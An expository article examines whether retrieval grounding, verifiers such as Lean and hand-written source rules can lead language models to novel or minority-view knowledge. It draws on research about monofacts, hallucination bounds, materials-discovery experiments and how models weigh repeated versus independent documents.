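# Can grounding and verification lead language models to new or minority-view knowledge?

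## Grounding, verification and hand-written rules: what each one constrains

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, most of it by people, so researchers disagree about whether it can state a truth that nobody has written down or that most writers reject. The dispute covers both a chatbot's answer to a contested historical question and OpenAI's claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

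Beyond training a language model, developers give it documents to answer from, check its output, and write rules about which claims or sources it may trust. These measures are all meant to reduce false statements. Whether they can also lead to new true statements depends on what each measure tests.

### How a model assigns probabilities

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might receive 0.95 and all the other tokens together 0.05. The program picks one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. If x is the question and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer y, then

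p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine these probabilities, to make the text in the collection more probable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe the result as an approximation to the training distribution, the spread of statements in the text, in which common statements weigh more than rare ones. If nine out of ten documents give one year for a battle and the tenth gives another, a model that fits them well puts about nine tenths of its probability on the majority's year, and no step of the training checks when the battle actually took place.

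Language models make errors even when their training text contains none. A model can easily learn the form of a sentence about a birthday, but no pattern connects a person's name with the date. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024) conclude that a model makes true statements because people happened to write the true claim more often than the false one. For *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the incorrect solutions all followed one consistent false rule and made up 60% of the mix, the model gave the false solution the higher probability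 in 72% of test pairs. When they made up 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, neither had an advantage in most of the set-ups.

The models gave somewhat less probability to scattered errors than to consistent ones. When each correct solution was paired with one randomly chosen error, a model with 86 million parameters put 59% of the probability on the correct solution. Matching frequency alone would have given 50%. Krestnikov's largest models had about 3 billion parameters, and he makes no claim about commercial ones. Commercial models are also trained further after the initial fit, often on human ratings of their answers, and Kalai and colleagues note that such training has reduced the output of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

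### The three constraints

Grounding means making a model answer from supplied material and not from memory alone. This is usually done with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents and the model writes its answer from them. Suppose a visitor asks a library's chatbot about Sunday opening hours. From memory, the model would probably give hours that are typical of libraries. With RAG, the search step finds the library's own notice (13:00 to 17:00) and adds it to the question, so the probability of an answer y becomes p(y | x, d) instead of p(y | x), where x is the question and d is the notice. If the notice is last year's, the visitor gets last year's hours. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) points out that retrieval is not automatically grounding, because the search may return stale, irrelevant, incomplete or deliberately misleading documents.

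A verifier is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a model's output. For example, a model asked for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 may output 81 × 99, then 89 × 91, then 83 × 97. A one-line program multiplies each pair and accepts only the last. No document has to contain the answer, and the program would work equally well if every book had it wrong. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) characterises a verifier by two numbers: the probability that a correct candidate passes, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong candidates that pass. For the multiplication program these are 1 and 0. They are worse for a handful of software tests, a laboratory assay, or a second language model acting as judge. Developers often train the next version of the model on the outputs that passed.

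A verifier can only accept what the model outputs. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard models give every finite text some probability above zero, if the sampling rules exclude nothing. A correct answer is therefore hardly ever impossible, but it may be too unlikely to appear in practice. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a thousand attempts.

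The strictest verifiers for mathematics are proof checkers, and Lean is among the most widely used. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, combines a formal language with a program that checks whether a proof establishes a theorem stated in that language. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem, for instance that the sum of any two even numbers is even, and then a proof in which every step must follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier theorems. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails, however plausible the argument looks. Avestimehr and colleagues class systems that use such checkers, including Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, as working under near-perfect verification. The kernel cannot detect a mismatch between the formal statement and the theorem people had in mind. Someone who types "odd numbers"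 for "even numbers" in the example can get a valid proof that the sum of any two odd numbers is even, which is true but not the intended theorem. The same mistake can occur in autoformalisation, where a model translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language such as Lean.

A hand-written fact rule is a statement or instruction that fixes what a model may assert or which sources it may trust. A pharmacy chatbot might have the rule "where sources disagree about a dose, use the national regulator's figure". The rule settles every such disagreement in advance, so nobody weighs the evidence for a particular dose. If the regulator is slow to correct a mistake, the chatbot will repeat it even when it has a better document. Rules can also steer a model away from official sources, as with xAI's instructions for its chatbot Grok to distrust the mainstream.

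Programmers can enforce a rule in code outside the model, for example by blocking any answer that contains a different number. More often, developers write the rule into the prompt, where it is only more text that influences the model's probabilities. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) show that such a rule can fall short. They gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about one attribute of a fictional person, building or company, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. When a social media user's table appeared twice, the models favoured that user instead. Adding an instruction to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition reduced this effect, but in most cases did not restore the original order. The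 models had to pick A or B without step-by-step reasoning, so a system that reasons first might follow the instruction better.

### Backing, agreement and truth

A source backs a statement if a careful reader would find the statement in it or could infer it from its contents. Sources agree on an answer if most of those that address the question give that answer. The statement "The bridge opened in 1931" is true if the bridge opened in 1931, regardless of whether any source backs it or most sources agree on it.

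Each property can occur without the others. For example, a chatbot that accurately summarises a flat-Earth pamphlet is well grounded, even though the pamphlet's claim that the Earth is flat is false and most sources reject it.

The history of flight that Felin and Holweg recount illustrates how an answer can match expert opinion without being grounded or true. Around 1900, eminent scientists held that heavier-than-air flight by humans was impossible. Joseph LeConte had argued in 1888 that no bird above 50 pounds can fly, and Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb also declared flying machines impossible. A model trained on that literature might be given only a table of bird weights and answer that nobody will ever build a flying machine. Most authorities would have agreed, but the table doesn't support the answer because it contains nothing about machines, and the Wright brothers' flight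 in 1903 proved the answer false.

Truth without the other two is very common and easy to overlook. A particular tree had a definite number of leaves this morning, though no document records it. A large number has prime factors even if nobody has tried to find them.

Agreement also differs from repetition, and Schuster and colleagues tested the two separately. When they printed the same table twice under the names of two social media users, the average probability moved about 34 points towards it. Printing it twice under one user's name, which adds no new source, moved it by 30. Naming two users above a single copy, which does add a source, moved it by only about 6. Most of the apparent deference to a majority therefore came from repeating the text.

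The constraints therefore affect different properties. Retrieval can supply backing, and a search that returns many documents also brings in agreement or mere repetition. A verifier can establish truth, but only about what it measures. For example, the multiplication program certifies that a product is correct, and a test suite certifies that software passed those tests. A rule about sources substitutes a chosen authority for backing, agreement and truth, so how often the result is true depends on how often the authority is right.

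### Novel knowledge and minority views

Novel knowledge is a true statement that no source available to the model contains. A minority view is a claim, true or false, that some sources state and most omit or reject.

Felin and Holweg illustrate the second with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained in 1633 on everything published up to then. The collection could include Copernicus's 1543 book on the Sun-centred system, but it would be far outnumbered by texts from many centuries of Earth-centred astronomy. They argue that, if asked about Galileo, the model's answer would favour Ptolemy. Krestnikov's results give this some support, since Ptolemaic astronomy was a consistent false system with a large numerical advantage, though he tested artificial arithmetic rules, not rival sciences. The collection would also have held the astronomer Tycho Brahe's astrological writings,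 which were popular among educated readers. Word counts would not have shown that Galileo's claim was true and Brahe's was false.

For minority views, then, the material exists and the difficulty is choosing among sources. A search step can retrieve Copernicus's work just as easily as a crank's, and a policy of favouring outnumbered sources would promote both. Felin and Holweg concede that they picked the case of flight because the dissenters turned out to be right.

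Retrieval can't find new knowledge because no source contains it yet. A person or a system must first produce the statement, and then there must be a way to distinguish it from the many false statements that are also missing from the sources. Settling a minority view can also require new knowledge. Belief in powered flight was a minority view before 1903, and experiments settled the question by producing evidence that no library held.

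### New to whom?

Novel knowledge is defined relative to the sources available to the model, so a result can count as novel even if it is already known elsewhere. The philosopher Margaret Boden drew a related distinction for human ideas in *Creativity in a nutshell*. An idea has psychological creativity if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. It has historical creativity if, as far as anyone knows, no one has had it before.

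For language models, the distinction needs a third category, because the person judging the output usually didn't produce it. A result is new to the model if neither the training text nor the supplied documents contain it. It is new to the reader if the reader had not met it before. A pupil who first hears of Copernicus's theory from a chatbot learns something new, even though the model has processed the theory thousands of times. A result is new to the world if nobody had established it before.

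A claim can be new to a model without being new to the world. For example, a model might derive a theorem that is missing from its training text and unknown to almost every living reader, but that appeared in a 1960s journal nobody has digitised. Novelty to the model is also hard to demonstrate, since companies seldom publish their training data. Claims of novelty to the world rest on a literature search that found nothing, and a better search may overturn them. Lean can't show whether a theorem is new, because its kernel checks proofs of new and old theorems in the same way. Felin and Holweg stress that models excel at finding new ways to word what people have already written, so a new sentence is no evidence of a new claim.

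### The main positions

On one view, constraints can only return what people already know. Felin and Holweg argue that a model's outputs roughly represent existing human knowledge, random flukes aside. They extend the claim to retrieval, arguing that answers drawn from selected experts still reflect what those experts have written.

Others think an independent verifier removes this limit, because a test against the world or the rules of logic supplies information that no human text contained. David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward), call for systems that learn from the results of their own actions, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Avestimehr and colleagues give mathematical conditions under which repeated generating, checking and retraining would eventually find every valid item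 in a finite domain.

An opposing view is that verification only selects from what the model could already produce. On this view, checking answers and training on those that pass makes correct outputs more frequent but seldom adds any that the model couldn't produce before. Wu and colleagues call this limit an "invisible leash" and present it as a finding about current training practice, not as a law.

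The remaining position is that hand-written rules replace one bias with another. Whoever writes the rule decides which sources count, so the model inherits that person's errors instead of the majority's. One premise for this position comes from Schuster and colleagues, who argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context, since interest groups can capture institutions and a marginalised individual is sometimes more credible than the official account.

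## Rare facts in training data and the rate of discovery

A verifier can accept a new true statement only if the model produces one. How often that happens may depend on the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, call these facts monofacts and argue that training on more of them leads to more discoveries. They define a discovery as a true statement absent from the training data, so it is new to the model but not necessarily to the world. Their argument builds on an earlier theorem that linked monofacts to false statements. If both results hold, training on more monofacts leads a model to produce more false statements as well as more discoveries.

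### Counting facts that occur once

Suppose ten documents report one fact each. Fact A appears in four of them, fact B in three, and facts C, D and E in one each. Facts that appear only once are called monofacts, so the monofact rate is three out of ten, or 0.3. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses this rate as the probability that an eleventh document from the same source will report a fact that none of the first ten reported.

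To see why, we can remove one document at a time and look for its fact in the other nine. We would still find A or B, but not C, D or E. So three of the ten documents report a fact that none of the others do, and an eleventh document should report a new fact about three times in ten. This is a very rough guess with ten documents, but with a hundred times as many, the typical error is about ten times smaller. The method estimates only the amount of missing material and doesn't identify the missing facts.

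### Why a calibrated model makes errors

The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies this estimate to calibrated language models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements to which it assigns a given probability occur in real text, on average, with that probability. Training a model to predict text well pushes it towards calibration.

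In the ten-document example, about 30% of future documents will report facts that are not in the training text, so about 30% of a calibrated model's output must be statements that are not in that text either. Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as who ate what for lunch and where. Possible false statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones, and the model cannot distinguish them, so nearly all of that 30% will be false.

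In symbols, let H be the share of the model's statements that are false, M the monofact rate, c the miscalibration (0 for a perfectly calibrated model), q an upper limit on the ratio of true to false statements of the relevant kind, and n the number of documents. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

H ≥ M − c − 3q/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

If the monofact rate is 0.3, calibration is perfect, and there are a million documents and a million falsehoods for every truth, then for a 99% guarantee (δ = 0.01) the last two terms are 0.0003 and about 0.006, so at least 29% of the statements are false.

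The theorem assumes that each document contains at most one fact of the relevant kind, that the training text contains no errors, and that false statements greatly outnumber true ones. It also assumes that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in real text. Das and Srivastava (2026) note in *Innovation* that without the assumption about frequency, the error term grows with the number of documents until the bound guarantees nothing. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship empirically in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They claim only the general pattern, because the exact coefficients varied a lot with the type and size of the model and with the data.

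Kalai and Vempala don't conclude that errors are inevitable. Books and articles tend to appear in many places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references to them. There is also no statistical reason for arithmetic errors, because a rule determines the answers to unseen problems. Developers can also reduce errors by giving up some calibration. A model that only repeated its training text would make no errors in this setting, but it would be badly calibrated and would never discover anything.

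### A band of plausible candidates

Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that in science, existing data make some unseen statements much more plausible than others. A chemist who knows that lithium iron phosphate and lithium manganese phosphate exist would consider lithium cobalt phosphate more likely to exist than a random string of elements. If all unseen statements were instead equally likely to be true, and falsehoods outnumbered truths a million to one, a model could expect about one discovery per million errors.

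They therefore divide all possible statements into three groups. The first contains the statements observed in training. The second, the frontier, contains unseen statements whose probability of being true, given the training data, lies between α and β. The third, an arbitrary remainder, contains everything else, and there the old assumption of equal likelihood still applies and almost every statement is false.

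The ratio of discoveries to errors on the frontier follows in a few steps. Let F be the share of the model's output that falls on the frontier. Let γ be the average probability that these outputs are true, where candidates that the model produces more often count for more. The expected share of discoveries is then γF and the expected share of errors is (1 − γ)F. Dividing one by the other removes F:

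discoveries / errors = γ / (1 − γ)

Every frontier candidate has a probability between α and β, so the average γ does too. The ratio therefore lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β).

At a probability of 0.1, a model makes on average one discovery for every nine errors. At 0.5, it makes one discovery for every error. At 0.9, it makes nine discoveries for every error, but candidates this safe are mostly small steps from what people already know. If three quarters of the outputs have a probability of 0.1 and one quarter have a probability of 0.5, then γ is 0.2 and the model makes four errors for every discovery.

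A better model can concentrate on the most promising candidates, but on average it can't do better than β/(1 − β), because the remaining uncertainty lies in the data. Exceeding that limit requires new information, such as the result of testing each candidate. A perfect verifier would keep the 100 discoveries and discard the 900 errors, but one with a high false-positive rate would let many of the errors through, a problem covered in detail in the NOVA model.

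This account suits materials science better than mathematics. The probabilities α and β describe what the training data imply, however hard the implications are to work out. A theorem that follows from published axioms is already certain in this sense, even if nobody has proved it. Uzunoglu and colleagues put statements whose truth is determined by the data in the same group as observed statements, not in the frontier. Yet their introduction cites OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result as an example of the discoveries they mean.

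### Upper and lower limits on discovery

The ratio leaves open how many discoveries a model makes in total. That depends on how much of its output is unseen, and here the monofact rate comes back in. Let D be the expected share of the model's output that consists of discoveries. With probability at least 1 − δ,

D ≤ β × (M + c + √(3 ln(3/δ)/n))

A model's rate of discovery can't exceed the sum of the monofact rate and allowances for miscalibration and sample size, multiplied by the highest probability on the frontier.

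The lower limit needs one more quantity. Some of the model's unseen output misses the frontier and lands in the arbitrary remainder. If ρ is the share that does so, then

D ≥ α × (1 − ρ) × (M − c − 3q/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n))

where q now compares the number of true statements with the size of the arbitrary remainder. So the model must make discoveries at least at the monofact rate, less the error terms, multiplied by the share of unseen output that reaches the frontier and by the lowest probability there.

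Both limits still depend on the assumptions of one fact per document, error-free training text and many more falsehoods than truths. They also require that when researchers group statements by the probability the model gives them, no group contains both a frontier candidate and a statement from the training text.

For example, suppose the monofact rate is 0.3, α is 0.1, β and ρ are both 0.5, calibration is perfect and the sample is very large. Discoveries then make up between 1.5% and 15% of the output. Doubling the monofact rate to 0.6 doubles both limits, to 3% and 30%, but the actual discovery rate could still fall. A drop from 10% to 5% would satisfy both pairs of limits. The theory therefore makes it plausible that monofacts drive discovery but doesn't prove it, so the case rests mostly on the experiments. The theory also can't be used to predict the discovery rate in a real science,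 because nobody knows α and β for one.

Because the theory assumes error-free text, in which every monofact is true, it also leaves out minority views. A minority claim may be as rare as a monofact, but other documents contradict it, and the formulas have no term for contradiction.

### Recovering materials and DNA edits

For the materials test, Uzunoglu and colleagues used the Materials Project, a public database of inorganic compounds. They took training examples from the database as it stood on November 14, 2024, and tested on formulas that first appeared in the September 25, 2025 version. The two openly available models they used, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, have knowledge cutoffs of June and August 2024, respectively. Neither model should therefore have seen the test items in its original training or in the researchers' extra training.

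Each prompt listed the target material's chemical elements and properties such as its stability and whether it conducts electricity. It also gave the geometry of the material's crystal without identifying the atoms. The model had to answer with the exact formula, so a different formula that met all the requirements would count as wrong. This tests rediscovery, because each material was already on record and people wrote the prompt from the answer.

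The researchers controlled the monofact rate by choosing the training examples. They counted an example as a monofact if no other example in the training set had the same chemical system, meaning the same set of elements. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for instance, both belong to the hydrogen–oxygen system. This definition is looser than the one in the theory, where a monofact is a single statement that occurs once. They built training sets of equal size with monofact rates from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. In the first stage, they trained the models on 10,000 examples to give the formula directly, repeating this with three independently drawn sets for each rate. In the second stage, they added 4,000 examples with step-by-step reasoning that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had written after seeing the correct answers.

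They scored the models on a single answer (pass@1) and on whether any of 16 sampled answers was correct (pass@16). The rate of discovery rose with the monofact rate for both models, after both stages and on both measures. For gpt-oss-20b after the second stage, the pass@16 results on 1,000 test materials were:

| Monofact rate in training | With crystal geometry in the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
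| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

The model recovered about 213 of 1,000 materials when its training data contained no monofacts and about 278 when it contained only monofacts. The effect is real but modest, and most of it comes at monofact rates above 50%. Between 0% and 50%, the gain was 1.2 points, hardly more than its standard error. Removing the geometry lowered recovery by about 7 points at every rate but left the gain from monofacts unchanged, which suggests that the geometry did not cause the trend.

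The success rates also depend on someone knowing which of the 16 answers is right. When the prompt gave only the chemical elements, the model trained only on monofacts recovered 13.9% of the targets. It produced an average of 13.67 different formulas per target, or about 98 for each match. Some of the other 97 may also be real materials, but a chemist would have to check.

The DNA test used measurements published in October 2024 of how strongly short stretches of DNA activate a gene in three human cell lines. The model was given a 200-base sequence and a desired change in activity, and had to name the single substitution or insertion that produces it. A sequence counted as a monofact if no other training example overlapped with it by more than 150 bases. The dataset was published after both models' knowledge cutoffs, so the researchers set aside test examples at random instead of by date.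 Discovery again rose steadily with the monofact rate, for both models and on both measures.

These dates make it unlikely that the models had memorized the answers, but they don't rule it out, because a formula can appear in a journal years before a database adds it. Uzunoglu and colleagues checked this indirectly by measuring the probability the original models assigned to the database files for 1,000 old and 1,000 new materials. Both models assigned clearly less to the new ones. Answers could also have leaked through Claude Opus 5, which dates from July 2026 and may have been trained on some of the test materials before it wrote its reasoning. The first stage used none of that reasoning and showed the same trend, so this leak can't be the whole explanation. A stricter test would train a model from scratch on text from before a fixed date, as in Felin and Holweg's thought experiment about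 1633, and then ask it about later findings.

### Checking the explanation

Training sets with more monofacts also cover more chemical systems, so the gain in discovery might come from variety. To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues built training sets that each had 10,000 examples from 5,000 systems. At a monofact rate of 0%, each system had two examples. At 40%, 4,000 systems had one example each and the other 1,000 had six. Discovery by gpt-oss-20b still rose with the monofact rate, so the number of systems can't account for the trend on its own.

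The researchers tested the role of calibration by showing the model the same second-stage data three or five times instead of once. Repetition increased the calibration error, especially when there were many monofacts, without changing the monofact rate of the data. Discovery then stayed roughly flat across monofact rates. Repetition helped at low monofact rates, but a single pass worked best at high rates. The lower limit predicts this kind of weakening because it subtracts the calibration error from the monofact rate. More reasoning when answering raised the success rate but did not remove the trend.

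Monofacts from another field helped only a little. When DNA examples were added to the materials training data, results on materials tended to improve as the monofact rate of the DNA data rose, though not steadily. Models trained on DNA alone did much worse on materials, and the monofact rate of their data made no difference. Rare examples therefore don't seem to give models a general ability to make discoveries.

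The predicted link between discovery and error appeared in only one of two tests. On materials held back from the 2024 database, discoveries and errors both increased with the monofact rate. On materials added by 2025, between 98% and 99% of the answers were unseen formulas at every monofact rate. That share could hardly grow, so as the monofact rate rose, discoveries increased and errors fell. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a shift in the data, since the later materials contain a noticeably different mix of elements and the theorem covers only new items from the same source as the training set. The 2025 result is encouraging for discovery, but the theorem does not cover that test, which is the closer of the two to real discovery.

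It is also unclear how far the result extends to commercial models. The researchers varied only a few thousand examples in the last stage of training, and they leave open whether monofacts in the much larger text collections used earlier have a lasting effect.

### The Novelty Horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) are much more pessimistic in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They argue that a language model can't reliably perform a scientific task if the task requires going beyond all combinations of the training examples, needs causal reasoning that the text doesn't encode, or concerns information from after the training data end. They think larger models, more data or better prompts won't help, because the limit lies in the way such models work.

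Their evidence is much narrower than the claim. They tested one model on one electrical circuit at two power settings. In the circuit, diodes limit the voltage during a deliberate short circuit. The researchers identify the model as GPT-5.2 but date the version they used to March 2024, before OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, so it is uncertain which model this was. They asked it to write a program that generates ten minutes of voltage, current, resistance and power readings, once from the power settings alone and once with the full experimental procedure. In parallel runs, they asked for the numbers directly. They compared the results with measurements from their own earlier work.

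The generated data were poor. Without the procedure, the program gave short-circuit voltages equal to the full supply voltage of 2.5 or 5 volts. With the procedure, all its voltages were below 0.3 volts, while all the measured ones were 0.3 volts or higher. The random fluctuations also lacked the slow drift of a real sensor.

The finding Kimuya and colleagues consider most striking is that resistance in the generated data equalled voltage divided by current almost exactly. The typical discrepancy was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, against 6 × 10⁻³ in the measured data. This match shows only that the program divided voltage by current, because they had prompted the model to compute the resistance. They take it as proof that the model did not treat voltage and current as separate noisy measurements, but the match would be just as close if it had. If a program records 0.6 volts and 2 amperes, it computes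 0.3 ohms, and dividing the same two numbers again gives 0.3 ohms however noisy they were. Their appendix describes programs that add separate noise to voltage and current before dividing.

The physical benchmark also has problems. Kimuya and colleagues judge the data against a modified version of Ohm's law, which they fitted to each dataset. On the real measurements, the fit had a slightly negative R², meaning that the formula predicted the voltage a little worse than always predicting the average would have. The fit was far worse on the guided program's generated data, so the comparison does separate real data from generated data. But it is weak evidence that the formula describes the circuit's true physics.

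They also didn't measure where the training data end. They assert, without access to the training examples, that the circuit lies beyond all combinations of them. They add that a future success should count as crossing the horizon only if developers have also fundamentally changed the model. On those terms, it's hard to see what result from an ordinary language model could prove them wrong.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Kimuya and colleagues claim that models can't work reliably beyond their training data, and a model that needs 16 attempts to recover 28% of its targets is not reliable. Occasional success can still be useful if there is a way to pick out the correct answers. The experiment by Kimuya and colleagues didn't include one. They applied their tests to the finished data and never gave the model the results or a chance to revise its program.

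They expect some improvement from connecting a language model to a circuit simulator, and they recommend building such systems. But they doubt that a simulator would be enough for phenomena whose equations nobody knows, because it would apply the wrong equations and return plausible numbers. That objection is fair for simulators but doesn't apply to a verifier that measures the real circuit.

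## Retrieval when the correct document is outnumbered

A language model that almost never states a minority claim from memory may state it if a search finds a document containing it. Most experiments on conflicting documents begin after the search, with the correct document already in the model's prompt, but in practice that document may never reach the prompt.

### How a correct document gets lost

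Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a town's mill burned down in 1874 or 1878. Four local-history websites give 1874, but the insurer's claim book gives the correct year, 1878.

The book may be missing from the index, the collection of documents the search engine looks through. If nobody has scanned and transcribed it, no query will find it. The same is true of forgotten mathematical papers.

If the index does contain the book, the search engine may rank it too low. Many systems score documents by the words they share with the query. An entry such as "Harker premises, total loss, Nov. 1878" shares no words with "When did the old mill burn down?", while the four websites probably use almost exactly those words. The model receives only the top-ranked results. *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) tested models that search for their answers. It took the top three results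 for each query and extracted at most eight sentences, about 1,200 characters in total.

The wording of the query also affects which documents are retrieved. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected documents on both sides of controversial questions by turning each question into two opposite statements, such as "Vaccines cause autism" and "Vaccines do not cause autism", and searching Google for both. Still, 13% or 16% of the questions had no usable document on one side (the paper's two counts differ). Someone who types a single question would probably find fewer dissenting pages.

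A search agent, a model that chooses its own searches and which results to open, may see a page in the results without opening it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, examined 100 runs of each of two agents whose search results always included certain added pages. One agent opened at least one of those pages in 74 runs, and the other did so in only 2.

Finally, the model may read the correct document and still give the other answer, because the remaining documents or the model's own memory contradict it. If the correct document has an 80% chance of passing each of the four stages (indexing, ranking, reading and weighing), it determines the answer in only 41% of cases.

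### When one document should outweigh four

The model should weigh the documents using probability. Let a document's reliability r be the probability that it gives the correct one of the two years. If both years are equally likely at the start, a document gives odds of r/(1 − r) in favour of the year it states. When documents err independently, their odds multiply.

If each website has a reliability of 0.6, the four together give

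(0.6 / 0.4)⁴ = 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1

or about 5 to 1 for 1874. If the claim book has a reliability of 0.95, it gives 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1, for 1878. Dividing one by the other leaves odds of about 3.8 to 1 for 1878, a probability of 79%. The single document should therefore prevail, and it would take eight such websites to outweigh it.

A small change in reliability reverses the result. If each website's reliability is 0.7, the four together give odds of (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, and 1874 becomes the more likely date by 1.6 to 1. But if all four took the date from the same newspaper article, they count as one piece of evidence with odds of 2.3 to 1, and 1878 is again more likely, by about 8 to 1.

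The model's memory sets the starting odds. If the model gave 1874 nine times the probability of 1878 before reading anything, the first example would end at about 2.4 to 1 for 1874 instead of 3.8 to 1 for 1878. This is reasonable if the memory comes from separate evidence. If it comes from the same four websites, which were also in the training text, the model has counted them twice.

So a system needs to know how reliable the documents are and whether they copy one another, and the documents rarely provide this information. A mistake about either can lead to the wrong answer. If the claim book's true reliability is 0.8, its odds are only 4 to 1, and four independent websites at 0.6 should narrowly outweigh it.

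### What models do with a group of documents

ConflictingQA (2024), an earlier dataset by Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein, paired one document supporting an answer with one supporting the opposite answer. Naphade's dataset, GroupQA, extends this to groups of documents. It has 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 15,058 paragraphs from web pages. Each question has about nine paragraphs on average, with roughly equal numbers on each side. Two other models labelled which side each paragraph takes. The paragraphs come without web addresses or dates, so the models under test could judge them only by their text.

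GroupQA records which answer a model gives, not whether the answer is true. Many of its questions have no agreed answer, such as whether the diamond industry helps economic development in mining regions. It can therefore show whether a model is influenced by repetition and by how many documents support an answer, but not how often the model gives the majority answer when the minority is right.

With all the paragraphs in the prompt, the four models in the main tests gave the majority's answer to between 68% and 73% of the questions. They may have produced that answer from memory rather than because more documents supported it. Compared with the models' answers without documents, adding the paragraphs changed the answer to only 10% to 22% of the questions.

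Naphade then gave each model only documents that opposed its initial answer, using 200 questions and adding up to ten documents. In one condition the documents were distinct. In the other they were paraphrases of a single document. The share of answers that changed was:

| Model | Distinct documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
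| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

In the mill calculation, paraphrases add no evidence after the first copy, while every independent document does. The models instead gave more weight to paraphrases than to independent documents. Schuster and colleagues found much the same with exact copies of tables.

The details make the models look slightly better. Where distinct documents changed an answer, it took an average of only 1.3 to 1.5 of them, against 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. So the first one or two distinct documents were more persuasive, and repetition gained the advantage as the number of documents grew. The comparison may also be biased towards paraphrases, because GroupQA has fewer than five paragraphs per side on average, whereas a model can paraphrase one paragraph any number of times. And the labelling models rated three quarters of the paragraphs "weak",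 so a clean rewrite of a good paragraph could well be more persuasive than several poor ones.

When the prompt already contained one document on each side, the models needed more evidence to change their answers, and extra paraphrases soon stopped making much difference. Distinct documents then influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, though paraphrases could still have more influence on some smaller models. The order of the documents mattered only slightly, with Llama 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the document that confirmed it came first.

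The models usually noticed that the minority's documents disagreed with the rest. They detected a conflict at least 90% of the time and assigned documents to the correct side at least 76% of the time. But they were poor at identifying what had influenced their answers. Naphade removed one document at a time to find the one that affected Llama's answer most, then asked Llama to name it. Llama was right for 26% of 200 questions, which is better than a random guess among nine documents but not good enough for a user to rely on. Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed the probabilities, but they had already answered by then, so the result is weak evidence about systems that reason first.

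### The case for following the majority

Favouring the majority is often sensible. If five documents err independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result for juries in 1785. Lone dissenters are also often wrong. If the dissenting document is right in one dispute out of ten, a system that always follows the majority is right in the other nine. To do better, the system needs a further sign of which dissenters to believe.

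Condorcet's result holds only if the documents are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of the five documents is right only 40% of the time, for example because all their authors share a misconception, the majority is right just 32% of the time. If the documents copy one source, they amount to one vote. A majority also takes time to change. A new finding starts as one document against everything written before it, so counting documents is least useful for the claims that matter most here.

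Ge, Wu and colleagues tested voting in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*. They took 3,180 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question and collected the top ten Google results. GPT-4 labelled 611 of the claims (19%) as having results both for and against, and these make up the CONFACT dataset. A model answered each question separately from each of the five most relevant paragraphs, and voting selected the most common answer. This scored about 80% with all three models tested, the highest accuracy of any method that ignored the sources' credibility.

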